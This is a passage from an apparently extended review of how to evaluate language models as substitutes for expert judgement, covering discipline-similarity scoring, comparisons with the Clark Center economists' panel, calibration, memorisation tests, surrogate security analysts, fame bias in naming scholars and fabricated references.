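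The most elaborate proposal is a Bayesian update, which starts from one estimate and adjusts it using new data. The researcher fits a curve called a beta distribution to the model's scores for a pair, multiplies it by the likelihood of the citation estimates, and takes the most probable value. The danger is that this method can make consistent scores look accurate. If Claude's scores for a pair average 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the fitted curve carries as much weight as about 575 yes-or-no observations. The citation data would then hardly change the result, even if Claude's answer was wrong in every run. The 13 citation estimates also aren't independent, since they all come from the same table of counts.

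All of these combinations assume that the models and the citations measure the same thing, which is doubtful. *Topic Is Not Agenda (2026)* tested four text-embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. A paper and the one with the closest text belonged to the same sub-field, as defined by citations, in 61 to 68 percent of cases, but to the same narrower research agenda in only 36 to 44 percent.

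Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How do large language models and reference analysis differ*, found a similar difference in bioinformatics, which applies computing to biological data. From titles and abstracts, language models mostly identified the contributing disciplines closest to a study's core content, while the references pointed to a broader range. Cheng and colleagues see the two methods as complementary and suggest combining them. For similarity scores, reporting the two numbers side by side seems better than averaging them, because an average would hide a large gap, which is informative.

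### Newer models

The three models in the experiment are long out of date. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Claude Sonnet 3.5* (2025) scheduled that model's removal from GitHub's coding assistant for November 6, 2025. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists February 19, 2026 as the retirement date of its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experiment's exact numbers are therefore weak evidence about current models, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

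The closest later study is about medicine. Bouajaja, Elfahim and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Modeling of Medical Specialty Relationships Using Large Language Models*, compared the 44 medical specialties that France officially recognises. They didn't ask for similarity directly. Instead, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and the small model Llama 3.2 3B rated how relevant each of 843 items was to each specialty. The items were families of diseases, teaching topics and technical skills. The researchers then calculated

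similarity = 1 − (average squared difference between the two specialties' ratings)

with ratings between 0 and 1. The similarity scores from Claude and GPT-4.1 had a correlation of 0.904. Llama's had a correlation of 0.683 with Claude's and 0.586 with GPT-4.1's. All three models had the same average similarity, 0.867.

This is a better way to ask because it is easier for a doctor to check whether a disease is relevant to cardiology than whether cardiology and geriatrics have a similarity of 0.87. It also keeps the definition of similarity the same for every pair and every model.

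However, the formula makes almost everything look similar. Suppose two specialties are each rated 1 on 5 percent of the items and 0 on the rest, and no item is rated 1 for both. Their ratings differ on 10 percent of the items, so their similarity is 0.90. Bouajaja and colleagues used 0.90 as a threshold for finding specialties that might be able to cover for each other in the short term, though they warn that the absolute scores need caution and that a high score doesn't make two specialties interchangeable.

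Each model rated each item only once, and no experts checked the results. The correlation of 0.904 shows that two strong models can agree closely on a pattern of similarities, but not that the pattern is right. It also does not prove that newer models are better than the ones Cantone and colleagues tested, because the task was different and the earlier study reported no correlations.

### A better experiment

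A new version of the experiment could start with a question whose answer can be checked against a given database and year, such as "What percentage of the citations in physics articles go to geology journals?" In the 2023 data, the answer is about 1 percent. The percentage from geology to physics is about 2 percent, and a single symmetrical score would not show this difference. If a model does badly on such questions, there is little reason to trust its citation-based similarity scores.

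The researcher would choose one citation formula and one measure of vocabulary before seeing any answers. The model would receive a short definition of each field, matched to the journals in the data. One version of the prompt would ask about citations, another would ask about content, and a third would leave "similar" undefined. If the model's similarity scores match citations only when the prompt mentions them, the model is probably following the instruction. If all three versions produce the same scores, the model isn't distinguishing between the meanings of "similar".

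Each pair of fields would get its own request, in both orders. If the model fills in a complete table instead, the other fields may influence the score for physics and geology, and an early number can affect later ones. Separate requests cost more, but they avoid the formatting problems that Cantone and colleagues expect with larger tables. With 20 fields there are 190 pairs, so two orders, three versions of the prompt and five runs would take 5,700 requests per model. A smaller set of pairs would be enough to test alternative names, including some that should change the score and some that shouldn't.

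The researcher could test whether the model is repeating published scores by regrouping the database's more than 200 subject categories into new fields that nobody has studied. A model that does well on physics and geology but badly on the new groupings is probably relying on recall. Old scores may also no longer be right for some pairs of disciplines. Dias and colleagues found that the average similarity between disciplines had barely changed over the decades they studied, but that the language of physics had moved steadily closer to that of biology and computer science.

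A repeat of the comparison should include the humanities. Cantone and colleagues suggest that language models could be especially valuable there, because humanities scholars publish many books, which citation databases cover poorly. But they left the humanities out of the nine-field list, the only list they compared with citations. The reference answer for these fields would have to come from another source, such as the vocabulary of books or a panel of scholars.

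The report would then give the rank correlation and the average error for each model, along with the results of two simple alternatives. One gives every pair the same score, and the other gives a high score to pairs of fields in the same broad branch of learning and a low score to all others. A model that can't beat the second adds little to what a university's list of faculties already shows.

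## Comparing the answers with what experts say

The reference answer to "What do economists think of rent control?" has to come from economists. Economics is convenient for this comparison because a panel of prominent economists has voted on hundreds of propositions since 2011, and the votes are public. The University of Chicago's Clark Center runs the panel. Each member picks one of five answers, from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", and rates their confidence from 1 to 10.

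### Matching the question to the survey

In 2012 the panel voted on a statement about rent control, which appears on the Clark Center's *Rent Control* page. The statement was that local limits on rent increases had a positive impact over three decades on "the amount and quality of broadly affordable rental housing". People often cite the result as proof that economists oppose rent control, but an economist could reject the statement and still support rent control for protecting existing tenants. A fair test therefore gives the model the panel's exact wording.

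One policy can also produce several reference answers. In 2024 the panel considered a plan to cap rent increases by large landlords at 5 percent a year. The Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists* reports that 74 percent disagreed that the cap would make middle-income Americans substantially better off, and 72 percent agreed that it would substantially reduce the supply of apartments. Another 79 percent disagreed that it would substantially reduce inequality, and 21 percent were uncertain. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page, since September 2022 a "substantial" effect has meant one large enough to matter for the behaviour involved. An economist who expects a small benefit should therefore vote "Disagree", and a model needs to be given the same definition.

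The reference answer also depends on how the votes are counted. An article from the Rutgers Bloustein School reports that 81 percent of respondents in the 2012 poll opposed rent control, while PolicyEd's *What is rent control?* reports 95 percent. PolicyEd probably used the version that weights each vote by the economist's confidence. A model that answers 81 percent would match the first figure but be 14 points below the second.

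Panel members can also vote "no opinion". The Dangerous Economist's *Economists debate issues at new online policy forum* (2011) quotes the panel's rule that "uncertain" is for an expert who finds the evidence ambiguous and "no opinion" is for someone who feels unqualified. An "uncertain" vote is a view about the evidence, so it belongs in the reference answer. The evaluator can report "no opinion" votes separately.

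### The most common vote and the spread of votes

In the Clark Center's *Housing in New York* poll, 41 economists voted on whether a four-year freeze on the city's stabilised rents would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing. Nineteen disagreed, 13 strongly disagreed, six were uncertain and three agreed. "Disagree" was the most common answer, but only 46 percent chose it.

Suppose three models estimate how the votes divided. The last column shows the share of votes that would have to move to turn the estimate into the real result. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and real shares.

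| | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Uncertain | Agree | Right modal answer? | Votes that must move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 46% | 32% | 15% | 7% | | |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Yes | 54% |
| Model B | 45% | 34% | 15% | 6% | Yes | 2% |
| Model C | 38% | 42% | 13% | 7% | No | 10% |

Model A gives the panel's most common answer, but a reader would think that the economists were unanimous. Model C gets the most common answer wrong but describes the panel much better. An evaluator who scores only the most common answer would rank Model A higher.

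*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to get a spread of opinion from a model: simulating many individuals and adding up their answers, or asking the model directly for the share of people giving each answer. Direct estimates were much more accurate in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which used surveys of the general public. On the US General Social Survey, the distance from the real distribution (where 0 is a perfect match) was 0.011 to 0.023 when models estimated the shares and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. The models may have memorized some of those results, since the survey is famous.

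*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used unpublished data from a 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea, which the models were unlikely to recall. Some models matched the average well but matched the distribution less well than a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions. None of these studies tested experts, but they are a good reason to check the spread directly.

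### Fifteen models and 885 propositions

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) is the largest comparison with experts. It uses 885 propositions from the Clark Center's US, European and finance panels. The data include 45,983 responses from 179 economists between November 2011 and January 2026. About 8,200 are abstentions, leaving roughly 37,700 votes.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They told each model it was an expert academic economist, listed the five answers, and asked for a one- or two-sentence reason and a confidence from 1 to 10. Each model answered each question once, at temperature zero. Thirteen of the 15 ran without extended reasoning and might have scored higher with it. Newer models have since replaced most of the 15.

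Gemini 3.0 Flash gave the experts' most common answer most often, on 64.6 percent of the propositions. GPT-5.2 gave it on nine fewer propositions, or 63.6 percent, and Grok 4.1 came last with 45.2 percent. The margin of error is about 3 points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. GPT-4o, from 2024, came third, which suggests that newer models were not clearly better at this task. Every model did 3 to 16 points worse on propositions about what the government should do than on factual ones.

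Gürdal and Torul don't report how often "Agree" was the modal answer, so readers can't tell how well a program that always answered "Agree" would have done. Most models were also within one step of the modal answer at least 85 percent of the time. But that is a lenient test, because 82 percent of the economists' votes were within one step of "Agree".

The next table compares all the economists' responses with the models' average. The middle column leaves out the abstentions.

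| Vote | Economists, all responses | Economists, votes only | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| Abstained | 17.9% | | 0% |

The prompt gave the models no way to abstain, so the fact that they never did is no evidence about whether they would decline a question outside their knowledge.

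Gürdal and Torul suspect that the tuning stage pushes models toward neutral answers, which would explain the lack of "Strongly Agree" answers. But the models chose "Strongly Disagree" almost as often as the economists did, so they did not avoid strong answers in general. Asking for a single answer probably also explains some of the gap. In the New York poll, nearly a third of the economists strongly disagreed, but a model that always gave the most common answer would never show this. It would be better to compare the models' share of "Strongly Agree" answers with the share of propositions on which that was the economists' most common answer.

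Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Uncertain" about a third of the time, and more often when the economists disagreed. Grok 4.1 answered "Uncertain" less than 1 percent of the time, no matter how much the economists disagreed.

### Why economists scored lower than the models

Individual economists matched the most common answer 52.4 percent of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models did. This doesn't show that the models had better judgement.

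The economists' score is the average share of votes that went to the most common answer. In the New York poll it is 19 out of 41, or 46 percent. Of the other 22 economists, 13 missed only because they disagreed more strongly than those 19. If the panel were more divided, the score would fall even if every member knew just as much economics. A program that looked up the published results would score 100 percent without knowing any economics.

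The economists were also giving their own views, not guessing what their colleagues would say. In a fair contest, both economists and models would predict the most common vote.

*EconCausal* (2025) is closer to a fair comparison because it gave three economists and a set of models the same questions and scored them against the same answer key. On one task, the economists got 23.3 percent right and the proprietary models got 50.3 percent. But each economist answered only ten questions per task, so the human score represents seven right answers out of 30. How the economists compared with the models also varied by task.

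### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 35 right, or 70 percent. It gives another 50 with 60 percent confidence and gets 30 right, or 60 percent. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the first group and well calibrated on the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group, which is 10 percentage points here.

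Another measure, the Brier score, is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both measures. Gürdal and Torul counted an answer as right if it matched the most common vote, and treated a confidence of 7 out of 10 as 70 percent.

| | Average confidence | Matched the modal answer | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
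| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 64% | 6 points | 0.238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 59% | 10 points | 0.247 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 85% | 65% | 21 points | 0.270 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84% | 45% | 39 points | 0.396 |
| Economists | 58% | 52% | 22 points | 0.321 |

A model that always stated a confidence of 5 out of 10 would get a Brier score of 0.25, and only GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. Even GPT-5.2 would have improved its score to 0.231 by stating 64 percent every time. A reader would therefore have learned little by comparing the confidence stated in different answers.

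Gürdal and Torul report that the models were well calibrated on settled questions but badly overconfident on contested ones. On some groups of finance and macroeconomics questions, accuracy fell below 40 percent while confidence stayed high.

Some models' confidence was most informative on contested questions. On the one-third of propositions that most divided the economists, Grok 4's accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each extra point of confidence, GPT-4o's by 12 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely rose. On settled questions, higher confidence rarely meant higher accuracy. Even if a model is overconfident on average, its confidence can therefore help users decide which of its answers to check.

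The economists' calibration error of 22 points is misleading. An economist who gives a confidence of 9 is rating confidence in their own view, not the chance that their colleagues share it. In the New York poll, economists who strongly disagreed had an average confidence of 7.9, compared with 6.4 for those who merely disagreed, but the scoring counts those who strongly disagreed as wrong. pstblog (2016) had earlier found that confidence was also higher for "strongly" votes across about 7,000 of the panel's votes.

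Models that almost never answer "Strongly Agree" can't match the confident economists who do, even when both support the same side. This probably also explains much of what Gürdal and Torul call the "contrarian confidence effect", their finding that all 15 models were less likely to match an economist who was more confident. They attribute the effect to confident economists holding minority positions.

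### Contested questions or recent ones

The models' errors were slightly larger on more recent propositions. Gürdal and Torul measured the distance between each model's vote and the modal vote, in steps on the five-point scale. The average distance grew by 0.007 of a step per year, or about 0.1 of a step over 14 years.

A regression then separated the effect of the date from the effect of disagreement among the economists, measured by the standard deviation of the votes and the share of "Uncertain" votes. With these two measures included, the yearly increase shrank by 74 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. An increase of one step in the standard deviation added 0.43 of a step to the average error. Recent propositions were therefore harder for the models mainly because economists disagreed about them more.

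The result doesn't show why the models are less accurate when experts disagree. Some of the effect comes from using the panel's modal answer as the standard, because a few votes can decide which answer is modal when the panel is divided. If someone drew a new panel of 41 economists from a population with the same views on the New York rent freeze, "Disagree" would be the modal answer only about six times in seven. On a more divided question, a new panel would match the original modal answer even less often. Gürdal and Torul could have estimated this limit on accuracy by splitting the panel in half and checking how often the two halves had the same modal answer.

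They blame the rest on training text, which they think lacks a clear signal on disputed questions. That is plausible. According to Dawn, Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl studied the panel and found close to full consensus where the past literature was large, and differences of opinion where evidence was thinner. But if economists disagree where there is little evidence, a model that reasoned carefully from the evidence would also struggle there. The regression doesn't show whether a model lacks text to repeat or evidence to reason from.

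### Propositions newer than the training data

A model can't have memorised a vote that took place after its training cutoff. If it relies on memory, its errors should rise sharply for votes after that date. Gürdal and Torul tested this by comparing propositions from the 18 months before the cutoff with those from the 18 months after it.

They did this for only two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, because the newer ones had too few propositions after their cutoffs. Gemini's error rose by 0.213 of a step, a sizeable increase given that its average error over all propositions was about half a step or more. Chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about 3 percent of the time (p = 0.028). Haiku's error fell by 0.053, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.664).

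This is weak evidence of memorisation. If neither model had a real jump, at least one of two independent tests would still give a p-value of 0.028 or lower about 5.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.972²). Propositions from after a cutoff may also be more contested.

Gürdal and Torul also say the two models differ, with Gemini relying on memory and Haiku possibly generalising. But a significant result for one model and an insignificant result for the other don't prove that the models differ. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.12, so the difference of 0.266 between the models has a standard error of about 0.16 and a p-value of roughly 0.09. Both models are long out of date, so the test isn't direct evidence about current ones.

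### Nobel laureates and schools of economics

Gürdal and Torul also checked which economists' answers the models matched most often on the same proposition. Thirteen of the 15 models matched Nobel laureates significantly more often than other panel members, by 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points.

They also report a "Freshwater" bias. In economists' slang, freshwater economists are the market-oriented ones associated with Chicago, and saltwater economists, at coastal universities such as Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, are more open to government intervention. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest bias. It was 3.8 points more likely to match a freshwater economist than one in neither group, and 1.9 points more likely to match a saltwater economist than one in neither group. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 1.8 and 1.9 points. The freshwater figure, which uses economists in neither group as the baseline, was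 significant for 13 models, but it was higher than the saltwater figure for only ten models.

Abstentions could produce differences this small. The regressions use all 45,983 responses, apparently including abstentions, which no model could match. Suppose a model matches half of all votes cast, and laureates vote on 86 percent of propositions while other economists vote on 82 percent. The model will then match 43 percent of laureates' responses and 41 percent of the others', a "premium" of 2 points even if the two groups hold the same opinions. Repeating the analysis on votes alone would show whether abstentions explain the differences.

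The models also matched US economists more often than European ones. But the two panels had only one proposition in common, so the European economists may have voted on harder questions.

### Turning written reasons into votes

Gürdal and Torul suspected that the models' written reasons were more emphatic than their votes. To test this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five sample justifications for each proposition, one for each possible vote. They used a text-embedding model to measure the cosine similarity between each model's reason and each of the five samples.

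They converted the cosines into probabilities with the same formula that turns token scores into probabilities, setting the temperature T to 0.01. If the cosines for two votes differ by 0.02, the odds between the votes are exp(0.02 ÷ 0.01), or about 7 to 1. A difference of 0.05 gives odds of about 148 to 1.

The method comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), which used it to simulate shoppers. The researchers noticed that even opposite statements, such as being very likely and very unlikely to buy something, have nearly equal cosines. They used a gentler formula, which subtracts the lowest cosine from all five and divides the results by their sum. They averaged over six sets of sample statements and compared the results with 9,300 human responses. GPT-4o's simulated ratings were far closer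 to the human distribution than those it gave directly, although the researchers had tuned the sample statements to those surveys.

The next table applies different formulas to the same invented cosines.

| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Uncertain | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gürdal and Torul, T = 0.01 | 1% | 4% | 2% | 11% | 83% |
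| Same formula, T = 0.1 | 16% | 19% | 17% | 21% | 26% |
| Maier and colleagues | 0% | 18% | 9% | 27% | 45% |

The same sentence can be scored as a near-certain "Strongly Agree" or as an almost even spread across the answers, depending on the formula. Gürdal and Torul say moderate changes in T don't affect their main findings, but they don't list the values they tried.

With Gürdal and Torul's setting, the models' reasons had an average probability of 22.3 percent for "Strongly Agree" and 13.9 percent for "Strongly Disagree", which they take as a sign of strong convictions that the votes had hidden. The average probabilities for all five votes were between 14 and 24 percent. If the method matched reasons to samples at random, each would average 20 percent. The real averages are not far from that, so much of the apparent polarisation may be noise that the low T turned into confident votes.

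The votes the method derived had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.57 with the economists' average votes, so the method isn't pure noise. But the models' actual votes correlated more strongly in every case, at 0.51 to 0.78. A noisy measure would also explain why the paper found that, for 12 of the 15 models, stated confidence was unrelated to how clearly the reasons pointed to one vote.

The same measure produced the finding that the models' reasoning leans toward saltwater economists, while their votes lean the other way. The comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6's imitations of Daron Acemoglu, Emmanuel Saez and John Cochrane, not the economists' own views. The models' average distances from the three imitations were 1.10, 1.12 and 1.16, so the measure barely distinguished between them. Before anyone relies on the reported gap between reasons and votes, people need to read a sample of the reasons and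 judge which vote each one supports.

### Models in place of security analysts

In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) compared models with people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. They used six models, including GPT-4o and two small Llama models, and ran each prompt ten times at the default temperature.

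One study surveyed six professionals about the use of AI in their centres, then gave the models each person's role, experience and employer type and asked for matching answers. The match was weak, but the professionals also disagreed widely among themselves. Some questions concerned their own workplaces, and a model can't work out from a job title how much of a particular centre's work is automated.

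The second test was fairer. The models had to reproduce the overall results of an earlier study of 20 practitioners. Each model gave nearly the same distribution in all ten runs, so chance can't explain its errors. By one measure, the distributions looked close to the practitioners'. By another, most were far off. The second measure adds up

(model's share − human share)² ÷ human share

over all the options, so it heavily penalises errors on rare answers. If a model gives 10 percent to an option that 2 percent of people chose, the penalty is 0.32. The same error of 8 points on an option that half of them chose adds only 0.013. The models had the general shape roughly right but gave rare answers too much weight.

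The third test measured how well the models could reproduce annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025. Their answers matched the surveys poorly in every year and didn't follow changes over time. They matched surveys from before the models' training cutoffs no better than later ones, so the test gives no sign that the models had memorised survey results. However, because the match was poor throughout, any drop after the cutoff could only have been small.

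Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that models can help researchers test a questionnaire but can't replace the experts. Their models were old and their human sample was tiny, but the problem they found also appears in economics. On average, a pair of Gürdal and Torul's models gave the same vote 69 percent of the time, while a pair of economists did so 39 percent of the time. On the most contested propositions, the figures were 61 and 31 percent. Someone who polled 15 models as if they were 15 economists would see far more agreement than there is among economists.

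### Is the agreement an illusion?

Gürdal and Torul conclude that models' apparent replication of expert judgement is often "an illusion sustained by training-data density rather than genuine economic reasoning". Their evidence doesn't establish this. They didn't measure how much training text existed on each proposition, and expert disagreement is a poor substitute for that measure because it also reflects how hard the question is. The cutoff test found a jump in one old model out of two. The analysis of written reasons depends too much on the choice of T to show that the models reasoned badly. The claim may still be true, and a later section covers other signs that answers follow the training text.

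*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) notes that models asked to speak for a community such as physicists mostly reflect the views in their training text. That is a reasonable way to answer someone who asks what economists think, as long as the text is representative and up to date. But it is a problem for someone who wants an independent judgement of a new policy, because the model may only be repeating what economists wrote about an old one.

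A better test of the claim would use polls that the panel held after a current model's training cutoff, with web search turned off. The evaluator would pair propositions that divided the economists to the same degree, one on a heavily discussed subject and one on an obscure one. If the model did much better on the heavily discussed subjects, the amount of text about them would be a likely cause, since disagreement would be the same within each pair.

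## Checking whether the answer follows fame and volume of text

People write a great deal about some parts of a discipline and almost nothing about others, often for reasons unrelated to what experts think. A model can therefore repeat its training text accurately and still misdescribe the discipline.

### Four gaps between the text and the experts

A well-known result appears in far more text than an equally good result with three citations, because every paper that cites a result also prints its title and authors. To test whether a model's answers follow fame, an evaluator can choose works that experts rate equally highly but that differ widely in citations, and ask the model the same question about each. If the model fails mostly on the rarely cited works, its lists of important work probably follow fame too.

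Fringe researchers also publish, and experts usually ignore them, so the training text often contains their claims without a rebuttal. The evaluator can remove the names and journals from some fringe papers, some mainstream ones and a few that are sound but unorthodox, then ask both the model and specialists which papers deserve a specialist's time. The unorthodox papers are included to check whether the model simply rejects anything unusual.

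Some fields publish mainly behind paywalls. Titles and abstracts are usually free, so a model may have been trained on a paper's abstract but not its full text. A fair test compares the model's answers about free and paywalled articles from the same journal and year, with similar citation counts, using questions about details that appear only in the body of the article.

Experts also say a lot that they never write down. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe an early type of laser that often failed when scientists built it from circuit diagrams. Scientists working from the diagrams naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. Those who had spent time with a successful group instead copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept a crucial wire short. The reason this worked became common knowledge only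 later. To test whether a model lacks this kind of knowledge, an evaluator can interview several specialists separately, keep the practical points that they agree on and that a literature search can't find, and ask the model about those. The evaluator has to keep the answers off the web so that the test can be reused.

### The paper that physicists ignored

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent 45 years among the physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. He once sent a small group of them a paper arguing that detectors like theirs, which send laser beams through tubes under vacuum, could not detect the waves. A university physics professor had written it, and one physicist called it "professionally done", but the group chose not to study it.

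They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the author had achieved little. The journal and the paper mostly cited the same small circle. The style seemed wrong, and the paper looked like a typical attack on relativity, which they considered a dead subject.

Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements by talking to each other in closed groups, and rarely write them down. Language models learn from text, so they lack this training and are least reliable where knowledge is new. A model might give the same verdict because few papers support the fringe view. But counting papers would also rule out every new idea, and the physicists knew they risked missing "an unknown Einstein".

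Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, but never showed any model the fringe paper. Every model answered no. This fits their argument, because scientists have rejected that claim in print many times, but it doesn't test how models answer when scientists haven't rejected a claim in print.

Their other question, from April 2025, changed the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, one of three boxes contains a car and the others contain goats. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. Switching to box B raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models advised switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, though all ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted did. Someone who wants a goat should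 keep box A, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one, or take the open box if the rules allow it.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. Fourteen people replied, and Collins and Thorne excluded four of them, including one who answered only "yes", the same advice the models gave. Switching is also the right choice if the contestant still wants the car. The puzzle tests whether someone takes a hint, which has little to do with judging a physics paper.

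A defender of the models can also reply that most of the physicists' reasons rest on information that is available in writing. A model with a search tool can look up an author's record and a journal's citations. Collins has also published the list of reasons, so later models may learn from it why physicists dismissed this paper. That should help them judge the next attack on relativity, but perhaps not a new kind of fringe claim in another field.

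Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, once people have written about it. They think ChatGPT learned to handle an earlier variant with glass doors, which it had failed in 2023, in the same way. But Collins then tried a version in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT solved that too. They admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Unless someone had already written about that version, this is good evidence that the model was doing more than repeating discussions of the puzzle.

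GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, as an earlier section described, so Collins and Thorne's broader claim that models fail as soon as a question is new is no longer tenable. They do allow that computers can contribute to sciences with fixed and agreed rules, which may cover such problems. Deciding which papers to ignore is a different skill, and their argument about it is still plausible but untested.

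Nobody seems to have published a retest, so it is unknown whether the models of late 2026 still overlook the goat. A correct answer would now prove little, because the puzzle and the ten human answers may be in the training data. *Synthese* accepted the article in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2's training data runs to June. A proper retest needs a new puzzle, and testing the main argument needs fringe papers from after the training cutoff.

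### Who gets named

In a 2025 audit, Espín-Noboa, Méndez and four colleagues asked six open-weight models to recommend physicists three times a day for a month. Scholars based in the United States made up 30 percent of the American Physical Society's authors but more than half of the recommendations in every task. The models also favoured highly cited and productive scholars, and they over-represented White scientists and under-represented Asian ones.

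Some of this is what the user asked for. A list of the five most influential physicists should contain people with many citations, so comparing it with all the society's authors is wrong. It would be better to compare each list with the people who meet the request.

*Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Liu, Elekes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised scientists, using a dataset of 100,000 physicists. Recognition rose strongly with citations. The models were significantly less likely to recognise women and researchers from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and Liu and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's coverage contributes to these gaps. An evaluator has to compare researchers with equal citation counts to see how much of a gap fame doesn't explain.

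Citations are an imperfect measure of fame, though. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things, and counted how many models could state a specific true fact about each. Citation measures explained only about a fifth of the variation in that count. On average, 92 percent of the models recognised a named machine-learning method, 40 percent a working researcher and 12 percent a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only 9 percent recognised a person from the long author list of OpenAI's GPT-5 report. Researchers seem to become known to models mainly through something with its own name, such as a method or a prize-winning paper.

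The true gap may be somewhat smaller than the measured one. The grading model could give credit for facts it had learned, even if they weren't in the reference answer, but it had learned few such facts about obscure people.

*Remembering Unequally* (Kalhor and Mashhadi, 2025; published in a journal in April 2026) asked three models to name the main co-authors of 1,596 researchers in ten disciplines and eight regions. Half of the researchers came from the most cited quarter of their group and half from the least cited quarter. The table gives the average score for co-authors found, checked against the OpenAlex database.

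| Model | Highly cited researchers | Less cited researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 35% | 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63% | 35% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49% | 32% | 1.5 |

With Google Scholar as the reference, the ratios were between 1.9 and 2.3. The real advantage is probably larger, because the scoring accepted surnames that were only roughly similar. Under the strictest rule, DeepSeek's scores against OpenAlex fell to 33 and 10 percent, a ratio of 3.3. Kalhor and Mashhadi also removed lists that had no support in the reference data, which deleted the worst answers. Llama's averages imply that about 70 percent of its remaining answers concerned highly cited researchers, although only half of the requests did.

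They report that, with Google Scholar as the reference, the advantage was not significant for DeepSeek in clinical medicine or Sub-Saharan Africa, or for Mixtral in North Africa. With OpenAlex, the advantage was significant for both models in every discipline and region. Google Scholar lists about 15 co-authors per researcher and OpenAlex about 172, so the exceptions may come from Google Scholar's shorter lists. Llama had more exceptions, with both references, but it also gave fewer usable answers. A small gap isn't necessarily a sign of fairness, because a model's answers may be poor for both groups.

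The most direct test of the effect of fame is *Dreaming Up Authors*, in which Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the title and year of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. Their error score is 0 for a perfect list of authors and 1 for a list with no correct name. The score was above 0.98 for every model on papers with at most two citations, but on papers with more than 4,096 citations it was 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about a third. Zhong and colleagues also searched two open collections of training text and found that highly cited papers appear in them more often, which other studies assume without checking.

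The models had no option to decline, so a chatbot that can decline may invent fewer names. GPT-4o also held more information than its answers showed. When it had to choose among four possible teams of authors, it picked the right one for about 84 percent of the papers with at most two citations. It did worse when a wrong team contained a real collaborator of the first author, but still far better than chance. A model may therefore have information about an obscure scholar or paper that it leaves off a list, and a user can check by asking about that person or paper directly.

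### References that do not exist

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten small and mid-sized models that had no web search and looked for each one in three databases. Naser counted every unconfirmed reference as a fabrication. The resulting fabrication rate was 26.6 percent in language processing and AI, 39.4 percent in biomedicine, 41.8 percent in climate and environmental science, and 50.1 percent in structural engineering.

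Most of the unconfirmed references were probably real papers with mistakes in the details. Of these references, 58.3 percent nearly matched a database entry. A model with web search checked 75 of the near matches and classified 71 as genuine. Counting near matches as real lowers the overall share of unconfirmed references from 41.7 to 17.4 percent. Only about 2.5 percent of all the references resembled nothing in the databases.

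Naser attributes the differences between fields to the density of the training text. AI researchers post their papers and blogs openly, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. This is plausible and fits the finding that models know highly cited papers better, but Naser didn't measure how much text from each field the models had read. One of the three databases is especially strong in computer science and biomedicine, so a real engineering paper may be more likely to go unconfirmed. In the authorship test, after Zhong and colleagues had allowed for citations and a few other features, differences between fields explained only about 2 percent of the remaining variation. How often people mention a particular paper may therefore matter more than how much its field publishes.

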